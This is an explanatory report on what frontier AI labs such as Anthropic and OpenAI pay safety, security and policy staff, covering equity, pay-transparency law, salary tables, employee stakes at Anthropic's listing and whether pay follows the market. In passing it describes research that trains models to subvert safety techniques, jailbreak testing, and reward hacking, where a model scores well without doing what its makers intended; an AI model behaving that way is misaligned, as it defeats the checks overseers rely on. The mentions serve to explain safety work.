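# What frontier AI labs pay safety, security and policy staff, and what the pay does

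## The jobs, the parts of the pay and where the figures come from

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many of their technical staff do capabilities work, meaning research and engineering that make the models more capable. Other staff look for harm the models could do (safety), protect the models from theft (security), or deal with governments (policy). Base salaries for these three kinds of work commonly start above $200,000, with company shares on top, and observers disagree about the effects of this pay. Some think it only reflects the market for scarce skills. Others think it attracts the experts that safety work needs, or that it weakens the commitment and independence of people whose job is to warn about risks. To assess these views, readers need to know what the jobs are, how labs put pay packages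 together, and how reliable the public figures are.

### Three groups of staff

A safety role is a job whose main task is to find, measure or reduce harm from the lab's own models. The standard example is the alignment researcher, who works on getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Anthropic's advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes mostly experimental work. The researcher trains language models to subvert Anthropic's safety techniques and measures how often they succeed, builds tools to test jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), and runs experiments for the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards on a model to how dangerous its abilities are. Anthropic asks candidates for significant software or machine-learning experience but only "some familiarity" with safety research. Similar experience would qualify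 a person for capabilities work.

A security role protects the lab's models, secrets and staff from theft, intrusion and insiders. A trained model is a set of files that an employee with the right access could copy, so labs hire people to investigate their own colleagues. One such post at Anthropic appeared on the job board of Effective Altruism, a movement that encourages people to choose careers by the good they do. The investigator runs cases from start to finish, conducts sensitive interviews and searches security logs. The preferred qualifications in Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* listing include a fraud examiner's certificate, past work in government or defence, and experience with data that left a company by email, cloud storage or removable media. Candidates need no background in AI. Their other job offers probably come from banks, defence contractors and intelligence agencies.

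Policy staff deal with governments and laws, or write the lab's rules for how its models may be used. A policy manager in Washington meets congressional staff and agency officials, reads draft bills, writes the lab's formal comments on proposed rules, and explains to engineers at head office what a new requirement would mean for the next release. The lab is paying partly for the manager's knowledge of how Congress and the agencies work. The label "safety" may not fit this job well, since a lab may want the same manager to argue for a testing requirement and against a reporting duty.

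### Base, bonus and equity

Base salary is the fixed yearly sum in the contract. A bonus is extra cash that depends on how the person or the company performs. Equity means shares, or rights to shares, that the employer gives as part of pay. Total compensation is the sum of base salary, bonus and the yearly value of the equity. Anthropic gives a figure only for base salary in its alignment job advert, and says the full package "includes equity, benefits, and may include incentive compensation".

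Equity usually comes as restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares later, or stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at the price on the day of the grant. Employees earn either kind over time, on a vesting schedule. The most common schedule at American technology companies lasts four years. Employees get nothing for the first twelve months, then a quarter of the grant at once, then equal portions every three months. Anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested part, which gives people a reason to stay.

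Suppose a lab hires someone on a base of $200,000 with a $20,000 bonus, and grants 4,000 shares when each is worth $50. (These numbers are invented.) The grant is worth $200,000, or $50,000 a year over four years, so total compensation is $270,000 a year. The first 1,000 shares vest after a year and another 250 vest each quarter after that. If the share price then settles at $80, the 1,000 shares that vest in the second year are worth $80,000, and the same contract pays $300,000 that year. A colleague who joins at the new price with a grant of equal dollar value gets only 2,500 shares, so two people in the same job can earn different amounts only because they started at different times.

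Vested shares are harder to sell while the company is private, because private companies generally restrict sales to outsiders. Many therefore arrange sales themselves, often called tender offers, in which the company or investors it chooses buy shares from staff at a set price, up to a limit. If the lab does this at the end of year two, at $80 a share, and lets each person sell a fifth of their vested shares, the employee can sell 400 of their 2,000 vested shares and receive $32,000 before tax. They would then have 1,600 vested shares and 2,000 still to vest.

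Shortly afterwards the lab lists on a stock exchange and the price reaches $100. The 1,600 shares are now worth $160,000 on paper, but the employee has signed a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for some time after a listing. If the lock-up allows a tenth of the holding to be sold on the first day, the employee can sell 160 shares for $16,000 and must keep the other 1,440. If the price is $70 when the lock-up ends, those 1,440 shares will sell for $100,800 instead of the $144,000 they would have brought on the first day.

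Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq exchange on 18 November 2026 put a large group of lab employees in this position. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), the lock-up opens in stages. Staff, former staff, consultants and non-founder executives could together sell up to 10% of their locked holdings from the first trading day, with other restricted shares released 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), those four releases total about 1.3 billion shares, and another 1.7 billion should come free just after the company reports its results for 2026. Both totals include shares held by people other than staff. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, trading opened at $111.50, and the price was $88.30 by the close on the third day, so an employee's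 holding lost about a fifth of its value at the opening price before the employee could sell most of it.

Waiting can cost employees more than that if the share price falls. *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, in The Information, recounts how shares in the AI chip maker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it listed, which reduced the value of the shares employees still held. Some holders can avoid part of the wait by selling in the offering itself. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, provides for existing stockholders to do this. It also describes a Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. This stock carries a vote on a few limited matters but no economic rights, so it isn't part of anyone's pay.

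### Why pay bands are public, and what they omit

Labs publish pay bands, the lowest and highest base salary for a job, mainly because US state laws require it. California's law matters most because Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco. It requires employers with 15 or more employees to include the band in every job posting, and a link to the band is not enough. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' guidance, *California Equal Pay Act and Pay Transparency Law*, this applies to any job that someone might ever fill in California, including remotely.

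New York State's rule covers employers of four or more people, according to the definitions published by the New York State Senate, and has applied since September 2023, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. Washington, D.C., where many policy staff work, followed in 2024. The Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Issues Business Advisory on Wage Transparency Requirements* tells every employer with staff in the District to give minimum and maximum pay in all postings. Morgan Lewis' *Virginia Law Will Require Pay Transparency, Restrict Employers from Seeking Wage History* (2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, New Jersey and several other states with such rules. Virginia, Maine and Connecticut joined them or tightened existing rules between July and October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Midyear Pay Transparency Update* (2026).

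Legal definitions of a pay band differ, which affects comparisons. Until the end of 2025, a Californian band was the range an employer reasonably expected to pay for the position. Since January 2026, it has been a good-faith estimate of pay "upon hire". *California Amends Pay Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, interprets "good faith" as an attempt to stop employers from posting meaningless ranges. A 2025 band could therefore include what someone might earn after several raises, while a 2026 band should cover starting pay only, and some of the difference between the two years' adverts may come from the new wording. In Maine, an employer may also base its range on what people in equivalent jobs already earn, as Proskauer's *New Wage Disclosure and Salary History Obligations for Employers* notes.

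California's penalties for omitting pay ranges from job postings are too small to deter a frontier lab. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, sets a penalty of $100 to $10,000 per violation, and an employer pays nothing for a first violation if it corrects its postings. Labs seem to comply anyway, perhaps because applicants can easily spot a missing pay range.

Equity is the largest omission from a posted pay band. Californian employers need only post salary, even though the California Department of Industrial Relations counts stock and stock options as wages when it enforces equal pay between the sexes. New York's proposed regulations would not require employers to post bonuses or stock options either, but they would ban open-ended ranges such as "$20 per hour and up", according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Proposes Pay Transparency Regulations*.

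Applicants also have trouble working out a job's level, its rank within the company, which typically determines both the base salary and the size of the share grant. According to AI Safety Careers' copy of the investigator's advert, *Insider Risk Investigator*, the years of experience "will correlate with the internal job level requirements for the position", which does little to help people outside the company identify the level.

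A pay band also doesn't show where in it the offers fall. Anthropic's band for the alignment researcher is only $25,000 wide, so taking the midpoint introduces little error, but the band for the insider-risk investigator is $60,000 wide. Offers can fall outside the band too. New York defines the range by what the employer believes on the day of the posting, so a higher offer made later to a strong candidate doesn't necessarily break the law.

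### How far to trust each kind of source

For the question of what a particular safety, security or policy job pays, the main sources rank roughly as follows.

| Source, most useful first | What it gives | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's own advert | Base band for one job at one date | The employer picks the width and leaves out the value of the equity |
| Visa filings | Base wage the employer offers a foreign worker | Foreign hires only; vague job titles hide who does safety work |
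| Stock-market prospectus | Executives' pay and share grants across the company | The company writes it to sell shares and ward off lawsuits |
| Nonprofit tax returns | Pay of officers and the best-paid staff | Top of the scale only, and a year or more late |
| Copies on job boards | The band on the day of copying | Old bands stay up; boards shorten the text |
| Self-reported pay sites | Total compensation, often with level and equity | Nobody checks most entries, and the people who report may be untypical |

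The middle of that ranking is debatable. A prospectus is stronger evidence than a job advert on anything it covers, because investors can sue over false statements in it, but Anthropic's has no separate line for the safety team. Its cover also carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, has not ruled on its accuracy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found most of the filing repetitious boilerplate and thought the company was trying to "sound as much as possible like a normal company", partly by playing down what it would give up for safety. If he is right, the slant affects the passages about mission and motive more than the accounts.

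Job-board copies can be out of date. A February 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* advert on the job site Simplify gives a pay range $25,000 lower at the bottom and $30,000 lower at the top than the 2026 copies for what looks like nearly the same job. The page is labelled "Confirmed live in the last 24 hours", which doesn't help a reader who finds it a year later. The two 2026 copies, at Effective Altruism and AI Safety Careers, give identical figures, which is a reasonable test of accuracy when the original advert has gone.

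Self-reported sites come last, but they are often the only public source for equity and level. Their totals may not be comparable, because one contributor may value shares at the price on the day of the grant and another at the latest price. In the invented example above, that choice alone changes the total from $270,000 to $300,000.

### When a person takes the job

An outside option is the best other job a person could take, with its pay. A person takes the lab's offer when the pay, plus the value they put on the work, at least equals the same sum for the outside option:

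*W*(lab) + *V*(lab) ≥ *W*(outside) + *V*(outside)

*W* is the person's estimate of their total yearly compensation, including a guess at what their shares will sell for. *V* is the amount of money per year they would give up to do this work instead of work they feel indifferent about. *V* is negative for work that troubles them.

Suppose a researcher has a government job offer at $150,000 a year and values doing that work at a further $60,000, so her outside option is worth $210,000. If a lab offers her $300,000, she will accept as long as *V*(lab), the value she places on doing the lab's work, is at least minus $90,000. She may therefore take the lab job even if she thinks the lab's work is mildly harmful.

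A compensating differential is extra pay for a job's drawbacks, or lower pay that people accept for its attractions. If the same researcher's *V*(lab) is minus $40,000, the lab must pay at least $250,000 to hire her. The differential is the $100,000 above the government salary, which makes up for both her dislike of the lab job and her liking for the government job.

A selection effect is a change in which kinds of people apply or get hired, rather than in how they behave. Imagine three candidates whose outside options are each worth $300,000 to them, counting both the pay and the value they put on the work. They value a lab's safety work at $10,000, $60,000 and $150,000. At a salary of $250,000, the second and third accept. At $300,000 all three do, and the average value that the new hires put on the work drops from $105,000 to about $73,000, even though no candidate values it any differently.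 Recruiting can also raise that average. The Effective Altruism board labels its listings, including the insider-risk job, with "routes to impact", and its readers are likely to put a high value on the work before they see the salary.

Nobody can observe *V* directly. Researchers can ask people about it, but people have some reason to give answers that flatter themselves. They can also infer it from the offers people turn down, but only if they know what those offers were.

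## What leading labs pay safety, security and policy staff

In its recent adverts, Anthropic offers most safety researchers a base salary between $350,000 and $500,000, and a few up to $850,000. Anthropic and OpenAI offer security investigators and threat analysts roughly $230,000 to $500,000. Anthropic pays the people who enforce its usage rules less than $300,000, and the salaries in OpenAI's adverts for Washington jobs average about $260,000. Staff in all these roles also receive equity, which for people who joined Anthropic early is worth many times their salary.

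### Safety research

Anthropic raised its pay band for alignment researchers in the first half of 2026. A January copy of the job advert offered $315,000 to $340,000. By 30 June, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000. The bottom of the band rose by 11%, the top by 47% and the midpoint by 30%, from $327,500 to $425,000. The job description hardly changed, and both versions list the same research topics, sample projects and modest requirements.

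Anthropic may now be using one advert to hire at several levels instead of one, which could explain some of the rise at the top of the band. The June version adds the same line as the insider-risk advert, tying the required experience to the job's level. Hiring at more levels would widen the band even if nobody's pay rose by 47%. The higher floor is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that the most junior person Anthropic would hire for the job now starts on at least a tenth more. California's narrower definition of a pay band can't explain the change, since it should have lowered the top.

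Anthropic also changed how it described the figures. In January it called them "expected base compensation" and said the package included equity. In June it called them an "annual compensation range" and dropped the sentence about equity. It still grants shares, since it offers in the June advert to match employees' donations of equity to charity. The June range also looks like base salary, because Anthropic says the range includes commissions and bonuses only for sales jobs.

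Job boards can misreport these salaries. Fast AI Jobs lists $350,000 as both the minimum and maximum above its copy of Anthropic's June advert, and the correct maximum appears only in the advert itself. The board's summary of research engineers' pay gives a maximum of $500,000, although it lists at least one such job that pays up to $850,000. Anyone who averages the headline figures on a site like this will underestimate what the labs offer.

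That $850,000 job is in Safeguards Labs, a new Anthropic team that looks for ways to detect misuse of its Claude models and to make them reliably refuse dangerous requests. The pay band in Anthropic's *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026) starts at $350,000, the same as for the alignment researcher, whose advert names no rank. This is odd, because "senior staff" is well above an ordinary senior engineer at most technology companies. Anthropic may post a wide range and negotiate the actual figure, or it may reward seniority mainly through shares. Either way, the minimum is a poor guide to what a senior person would get.

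The frontier red team has an even wider pay band. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* (2026), posted in April, has a range of $320,000 to $850,000, so one engineer could earn more than two and a half times as much as another with the same job title. A red team attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, and this one studies what very capable models could do if people used them maliciously. Its engineers build autonomous AI systems to study, including ones that control robots, and then build other systems to defend against them.

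OpenAI's best-known safety vacancy, advertised in December 2025, was for someone to run its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to track whether new models could cause severe harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Head of Preparedness* listed a single salary of $555,000 rather than a range, plus equity and, for eligible employees, a bonus. The head would lead a small team, decide how to test models for dangerous abilities, and make sure the results informed launch decisions. OpenAI has since closed the vacancy.

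The post attracted press coverage partly because of how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that he called it "a stressful job" in which the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". OpenAI had moved the previous head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024. The salary looks less remarkable beside Anthropic's bands, since an engineer at the top of either $850,000 range would earn about 55% more in base pay than OpenAI's head of preparedness. Outsiders can't tell who earns more in total without knowing the value of the equity.

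*OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security*, an undated blog post by Thinknum, gives $398,077 as the mean advertised salary in OpenAI's Safety Systems department, which includes preparedness. Thinknum, which sells data to investors, drew on 451 open OpenAI jobs, but few of them may have been in this department. If the midpoints of the advertised salary bands were round numbers, as few as 13 adverts would produce exactly that average, and with so few, one very well-paid vacancy could shift it by more than $10,000.

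Newcomers earn much less. Anthropic runs a four-month programme for people who want to try safety research, whatever their previous experience, and pays these fellows $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 in Britain. The American rate comes to about $67,000 for the four months. Over a full year it would be about $200,000, a little under 60% of the lowest salary in the June alignment advert. Fellows mostly use publicly available models and tools, and over 80% of those in earlier groups produced a research paper.

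### Security

OpenAI's pay for insider-risk investigators has also gone up, though the two jobs with pay figures are less alike than the two in the alignment adverts. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, compares them. In early 2024 OpenAI offered $140,000 to $275,000 for an investigator with at least three years' experience. In late 2026 it offered $230,400 to $500,000 in base salary, plus equity and a bonus, for a senior investigator.

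The bottom of the later band is 65% higher and the top is 82% higher. But the senior investigator needs at least eight years' experience, an American government security clearance, and the ability to write complex searches of security records and examine suppliers' hardware and software. OpenAI is paying for a more qualified person, so these percentages overstate how much it raised pay for the same work. Anthropic's adverts for an insider-risk investigator are closer to a like-for-like comparison, and the pay in them rose much less between early 2025 and 2026.

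Anthropic pays its threat-intelligence engineers $320,000 to $405,000, according to Huxiu. They track hacking groups that work for governments or organised crime, and turn what they learn into automatic checks of Anthropic's systems. Candidates need at least five years in the field, detailed knowledge of at least one such group, and the ability to write software good enough to run in those systems. The band's midpoint of $362,500 is almost the same as the $365,200 midpoint for OpenAI's senior investigator, but OpenAI's band is more than three times as wide.

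Thinknum found an average advertised salary of $407,500 across OpenAI's security staff, slightly above the average in Safety Systems. It describes these staff mainly as security engineers, who protect the models and the computers that train them. The midpoint for the investigator role is about $42,000 below the security average.

Anthropic and OpenAI now have more of these investigative jobs to fill. Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company whose figures Huxiu reports, counted 33 insider-threat openings at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI had 22, up from 9. Most such jobs pay $200,000 to $500,000 a year. Security chiefs at the biggest companies earn $1 million to $4 million, including shares, but that range covers large companies in general, so it is weak evidence of what either lab pays its own head of security.

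### Policy work and the enforcement of usage rules

Washington had the lowest average pay of the OpenAI locations that Thinknum compared, at $262,500. Seattle, where OpenAI hires many engineers, had the highest, at $337,777. Thinknum attributes the difference to the kinds of jobs in each place, and describes the Washington jobs as policy, governance and "federal partnerships". The partnerships jobs probably include selling to government agencies or managing contracts with them, so the average for policy staff alone could be somewhat higher or lower.

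Department names are a poor guide to pay at these labs. Anthropic's frontier red team belongs to its Policy organisation, partly because it turns its findings into demonstrations for lawmakers and officials. Its engineers are therefore formally policy staff, but they write code and run experiments, so in practice theirs is a safety role. Their top salary is more than three times OpenAI's Washington average.

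Enforcement analysts do safety work without being engineers. In July 2026 Anthropic advertised for several of them, each to deal with one kind of misuse of Claude, such as nuclear and radiological weapons, chemicals and explosives, or financial fraud. It wanted people with practical expertise in those subjects who could anticipate how an attacker would try to get past its defences. The pay was in the mid- to upper $200,000s, according to *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on a report by Axios. The article's introduction instead refers to "mid-six-figure salaries", which most readers would take to mean about $500,000. The lower figure is more specific and fits the other adverts better.

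An enforcement analyst and a Safeguards Labs researcher both try to stop people from misusing Claude, and they may well work on the same cases, but the researcher's lowest advertised salary is at least $50,000 higher than the analyst's. One possible explanation is that pay follows the market for scarce skills.

### Capabilities jobs at the same labs

The closest capabilities counterpart to the alignment researcher works in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from large amounts of text. Researchers there design new model structures and make training faster and cheaper. In January 2026, the pay band in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* listing was $340,000 to $425,000. The band for alignment researchers at that time was $315,000 to $340,000, so the most a new alignment researcher would have earned was the minimum for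 a new pre-training engineer. The midpoints were $55,000 apart.

The requirements differed a little. Anthropic asked pre-training candidates for a master's degree or doctorate and experience building complex systems, but told alignment candidates they didn't need formal credentials. The pre-training engineer could also work from Seattle or New York, while Anthropic preferred alignment researchers to live near San Francisco.

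Two other jobs from the same month involve reward models, which score another model's answers so that training can push that model towards answers that score well. Anthropic offered $340,000 to $425,000 to reward model researchers, the same as for pre-training, and $350,000 to $500,000 to engineers who make reward model training run reliably at large scale. These jobs are only partly capabilities work. For the research job, Anthropic welcomed experience with reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its makers wanted. Alignment researchers also study this problem.

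By June, alignment researchers had the same pay band that reward-model engineers had in January. Anthropic may have raised its capabilities bands over those five months, so the gap may not have closed. In the January figures, which are the fairer comparison, alignment is the lowest paid of the four.

Among OpenAI's departments, New Product Explorations had the highest average advertised salary, at $507,500, according to Thinknum. That is about $100,000 more than security and $109,000 more than Safety Systems. The department develops new kinds of products, so its pay is an imperfect guide to pay for capabilities research. Thinknum nevertheless concludes that OpenAI pays a premium for safety and security. Security does rank second among OpenAI's teams, but Thinknum's figures don't include an average for all 451 jobs, so it is unclear how large the premium is or whether Safety Systems gets one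 at all.

Neither lab's pay bands include the packages that companies negotiate with a few famous researchers. Meta recruited one with an offer reportedly worth more than $1 billion (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). Nearly all of that would be equity or bonuses.

The table covers Anthropic and OpenAI only. California's posting law applies equally to jobs there at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

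| Group | Job | Lab | Base salary | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Alignment researcher | Anthropic | $315,000–340,000 | January 2026 | Anthropic's own careers page |
| Safety | Alignment researcher | Anthropic | $350,000–500,000 | June 2026 | Anthropic, copy on Fast AI Jobs |
| Safety | Frontier red team engineer | Anthropic | $320,000–850,000 | April 2026 | Anthropic, copy on Career.com |
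| Safety | Safeguards researcher, senior staff and above | Anthropic | $350,000–850,000 | July 2026 | Anthropic, copy on Fast AI Jobs |
| Safety | Enforcement analyst | Anthropic | Mid- to upper $200,000s | July 2026 | Constantin, after Axios |
| Safety | Fellow, four months | Anthropic | $3,850 a week | 2026 | Anthropic's own careers page |
| Safety | Head of Preparedness | OpenAI | $555,000 | December 2025 | OpenAI, copy on an investor's job board |
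| Safety | Safety Systems, average | OpenAI | $398,077 | Undated | Thinknum |
| Security | Insider-risk investigator | OpenAI | $140,000–275,000 | Early 2024 | Huxiu |
| Security | Senior investigator | OpenAI | $230,400–500,000 | Late 2026 | Huxiu |
| Security | Threat-intelligence engineer | Anthropic | $320,000–405,000 | Late 2026 | Huxiu |
| Security | Security team, average | OpenAI | $407,500 | Undated | Thinknum |
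| Policy | All Washington jobs, average | OpenAI | $262,500 | Undated | Thinknum |
| Capabilities | Pre-training engineer | Anthropic | $340,000–425,000 | January 2026 | Anthropic's own careers page |
| Capabilities | Reward-model researcher | Anthropic | $340,000–425,000 | January 2026 | Anthropic's own careers page |
| Capabilities | Reward-model training engineer | Anthropic | $350,000–500,000 | January 2026 | Anthropic's own careers page |

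### What Anthropic spends on each employee

OpenAI had no shares to give when it was purely a nonprofit. Its 2016 tax return shows that it paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in cash. Ian Goodfellow, another well-known researcher, received more than $800,000 although he only joined in March.

For a present-day lab, the nearest thing to a figure for total compensation comes from Anthropic's prospectus. The company reported $1.7 billion in staff costs for the third quarter of 2026, according to Kabir, and it had about 5,300 employees at the end of that quarter. The cost per person is therefore

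$1,700,000,000 ÷ 5,300 ÷ 3 months ≈ $107,000 a month,

or about $1.28 million a year. Kabir's own figure, $106,920 a month, is more exact than the inputs allow. If the company rounded its costs to the nearest $100 million, the true average could be anywhere from $104,000 to $110,000. It is probably higher still if Anthropic was growing during the quarter, because the average number of employees would then have been below 5,300.

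Most of this money is probably not base salary. Even if all 5,300 people earned $850,000, the top of Anthropic's widest research bands, their salaries would total only $1.13 billion a quarter. At a more plausible average of $350,000, they would total about $460 million, leaving more than $1.2 billion. Bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes could account for some of the remainder. The rest is almost certainly the cost of equity, which companies have to record as an expense when they pay staff in shares.

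It is less clear how much of the equity the $1.7 billion covers. Besides the vesting schedule, many private companies require a stock exchange listing or a sale of the company before restricted stock units vest. American accounting rules generally let a company record no expense for such units until the listing or sale. The company then records a single large charge for all the time staff have already worked. Options usually have no such condition, so companies record their expense quarter by quarter.

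The third quarter ended on 30 September, about seven weeks before Anthropic listed. If its stock units depended on the listing, the $1.7 billion excludes their cost, and the average employee was earning more than $107,000 a month. If they depended only on time, the $1.7 billion already includes their cost. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results should show which is true, because staff costs would jump if the units had a listing condition.

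Either way, Anthropic could afford its staff costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the quarter. Staff costs were about a tenth of that, though the company still made an operating loss.

The average is also a poor guide for an applicant to the pay for any one job. It mixes researchers with salespeople, lawyers and office staff, and it includes shares at a value that accounting rules usually fix on the day of the grant. If the share price has risen since then, employees end up with more than the company recorded.

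### What employees' shares were worth at the listing

When Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million on paper. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, valued all employees' stakes at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gets its figure by applying the $83 price to the 2.8 billion shares listed in the final prospectus, about 1.77 billion under option and 1.03 billion as restricted stock units.

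This is a gross figure, because employees must pay to turn their options into shares. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives the average price as $2.91, so exercising every option would cost about $5.2 billion. Subtracting that lowers the average only slightly, to $42.9 million before tax. The total also includes unvested awards and may include options held by people who have left, but it omits shares that employees already owned outright.

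Some published totals are much larger because they count the founders. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, put the combined total for employees and the seven co-founders at $433 billion, based on the first day's closing price of $97.17. The founders' share is more than $160 billion. According to the article's headline, staff gained $430 billion "overnight", but that figure includes the founders' share, and most of the awards were valuable well before the listing. Fore also wrote that the total had fallen to about $350 billion once the price was back near $88. The lower price alone would have reduced it only to about $392 billion, so the two figures probably don't count the same shares.

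Very little of this wealth was cash at first. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, lists 23.6 million shares that existing shareholders planned to sell in the offering. Even if employees had sold all of them, they would have been less than 1% of the shares behind the staff's awards. The lock-up then limited what employees could sell on the market.

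The mean overstates the typical stake because a small group holds so much. The investment firm Hill estimated that 598 non-founder employees had at least $100 million each, as Fore reported. CNBC counted at least 400, according to an earlier article by Fore. Hill also estimated that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and that nearly everyone had at least $1 million, according to Cameron. These numbers come from models of how stakes were distributed, since Anthropic doesn't publish individual stakes below the level of its leaders.

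Hill's estimates suggest that the median stake is perhaps a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the mean. If 2,800 of 5,300 people have more than $10 million, the person in the middle ranks near the bottom of that group. The other 2,500 people have at most $10 million each, so together they hold no more than $25 billion, or 11% of the total. The richer 2,800 hold at least 89%, an average of at least $74 million each.

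A person's position in this distribution depends heavily on when they joined. In a hypothetical example using real share prices, two employees each receive a grant covering $1 million of stock at the price on the day they join. The first joined when a share cost $2.91 and got options on about 344,000 shares, which had gained $27.5 million at the listing price. The second joined at the listing price and got about 12,000 stock units. These were worth $1.06 million a few days later, when the price was $88, and the employee had to stay for years to receive them all. Since $2.91 is an average, some early employees paid even less for their options and did better than the first employee.

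Safety researchers are probably at both ends. Someone who joined in Anthropic's first year or two could easily be among the 598, but someone hired through the June 2026 advert almost certainly isn't. The newer researcher would receive a total of $675,000 a year, assuming a base of $425,000 (the midpoint of that band) and the invented $1 million grant spread over four years. That is about half of what Anthropic spends on its average employee.

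## The view that pay follows the market for scarce skills

The simplest explanation for these salaries is that labs pay the market rate. A lab that considers safety research vital and one that wants it mainly for appearances would both have to offer an alignment researcher roughly $350,000 to $500,000, because other employers would pay the same person about as much. If this explanation is right, the pay bands are poor evidence of how much either lab cares about safety.

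### Why safety teams pay close to the capabilities price

The argument rests on the overlap in skills between alignment and capabilities work, and some staff do move between the two. Rogelberg reported that when OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry from preparedness to AI reasoning, safety became only a related part of his job. Lilian Weng, who led OpenAI's safety systems team until 2024, reportedly rejoined the company in July 2026 to run its research on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI (新智元, *Anthropic CEO急了*, 2026).

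*Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) names Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as Anthropic's competitors for researchers and engineers. Meta's research scientists earned $305,000 to $581,000 in 2025, depending on seniority, with a median of around $400,000, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's June 2026 pay band for alignment researchers falls inside that range, and its midpoint of $425,000 is close to Meta's median.

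With *W* for pay and *V* for the value she puts on the work, as before, a researcher who could do either kind of work takes the safety job only if

*W*(safety) ≥ *W*(capabilities) − [*V*(safety) − *V*(capabilities)].

The part in square brackets is the discount she would accept to work on safety. Its size in practice depends on motives, which are discussed later. Under this formula, if a rival pays $425,000 and her discount is $50,000, the safety team must pay at least $375,000, whatever the lab thinks of safety research.

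If the market sets pay, a lab's opinion of safety work should show in how many safety researchers it hires and how much computing power it gives them, not in their salaries. Similarly, a hospital and a casino pay much the same price for a unit of electricity, whatever they use it for. Anthropic's vacancies are a weak indicator of its hiring priorities. Fore counted more than 500 in August 2026, with about 90 in sales, over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. The research total doesn't separate safety from capabilities, so it doesn't show how many safety researchers Anthropic was seeking.

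Still, the pay is some evidence of how much a lab values alignment research. A lab that saw no use in the research wouldn't pay $425,000 plus shares for it, so it must think the last researcher it hired is worth at least that much. The use might be commercial. Research on reward hacking, for example, probably makes models more reliable for customers as well as safer.

### How a rival's offer moves a band

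Suppose a lab pays each of its ten alignment researchers $330,000, within a band of $315,000 to $340,000. (The band is Anthropic's from January 2026; everything else is invented.) Each researcher would give up a different amount of pay per year to stay in safety work, from $15,000 to $150,000 in steps of $15,000. A rival offers one of them $430,000 and similar equity to do capabilities work. She would give up $45,000 to stay, so her lab needs to pay her at least $385,000 to keep her, which is $45,000 above the top of its band.

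An exception for her alone would cost the lab $55,000 a year, but her colleagues do the same work and would want the same raise. Raising all ten salaries to $385,000 would cost $550,000 a year, so letting her leave looks cheaper than keeping her.

The calculation changes if the rival would hire any of the ten. Six of them would leave at $330,000, but only two would leave at $385,000. The raise keeps four more people, and each in effect costs the lab $440,000 a year, made up of $385,000 in salary and a $55,000 raise for a colleague who would have stayed anyway. If the lab thinks a researcher is worth more than that, it raises the pay band. It then offers the next applicant 17% more, even though nobody at the lab has changed their views on safety.

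Anthropic's practice fits the second half of this example better than the first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that the company assigns each new hire a level and that "we don't negotiate that level" (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). Anthropic refused to raise individual salaries in response to Meta's offers. Sam Altman and Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, also said they wouldn't match such offers, according to Fortune. So a single offer probably doesn't change a pay band at Anthropic. But a company that won't bargain with individuals can only respond to the market by changing the pay for a whole level, and the jump in Anthropic's alignment band in the first half of 2026 could be such a response.

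Chinese labs show more clearly how one person's offer affects everyone else. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes a dinner at which AI researchers guessed how much a departing colleague's pay had risen. The highest guess was 50%, but the colleague's pay had tripled, from 1 million to 3 million yuan (very roughly $140,000 to $420,000), and everyone at the table revised their idea of their own worth. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company said that the least an ordinary colleague would accept had doubled in a year, from a little over 1 million yuan to a little over 2 million. These are anecdotes from people with an interest in high salaries, but they describe a rise that extended well beyond top researchers.

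### Meta's offers and the superstar effect

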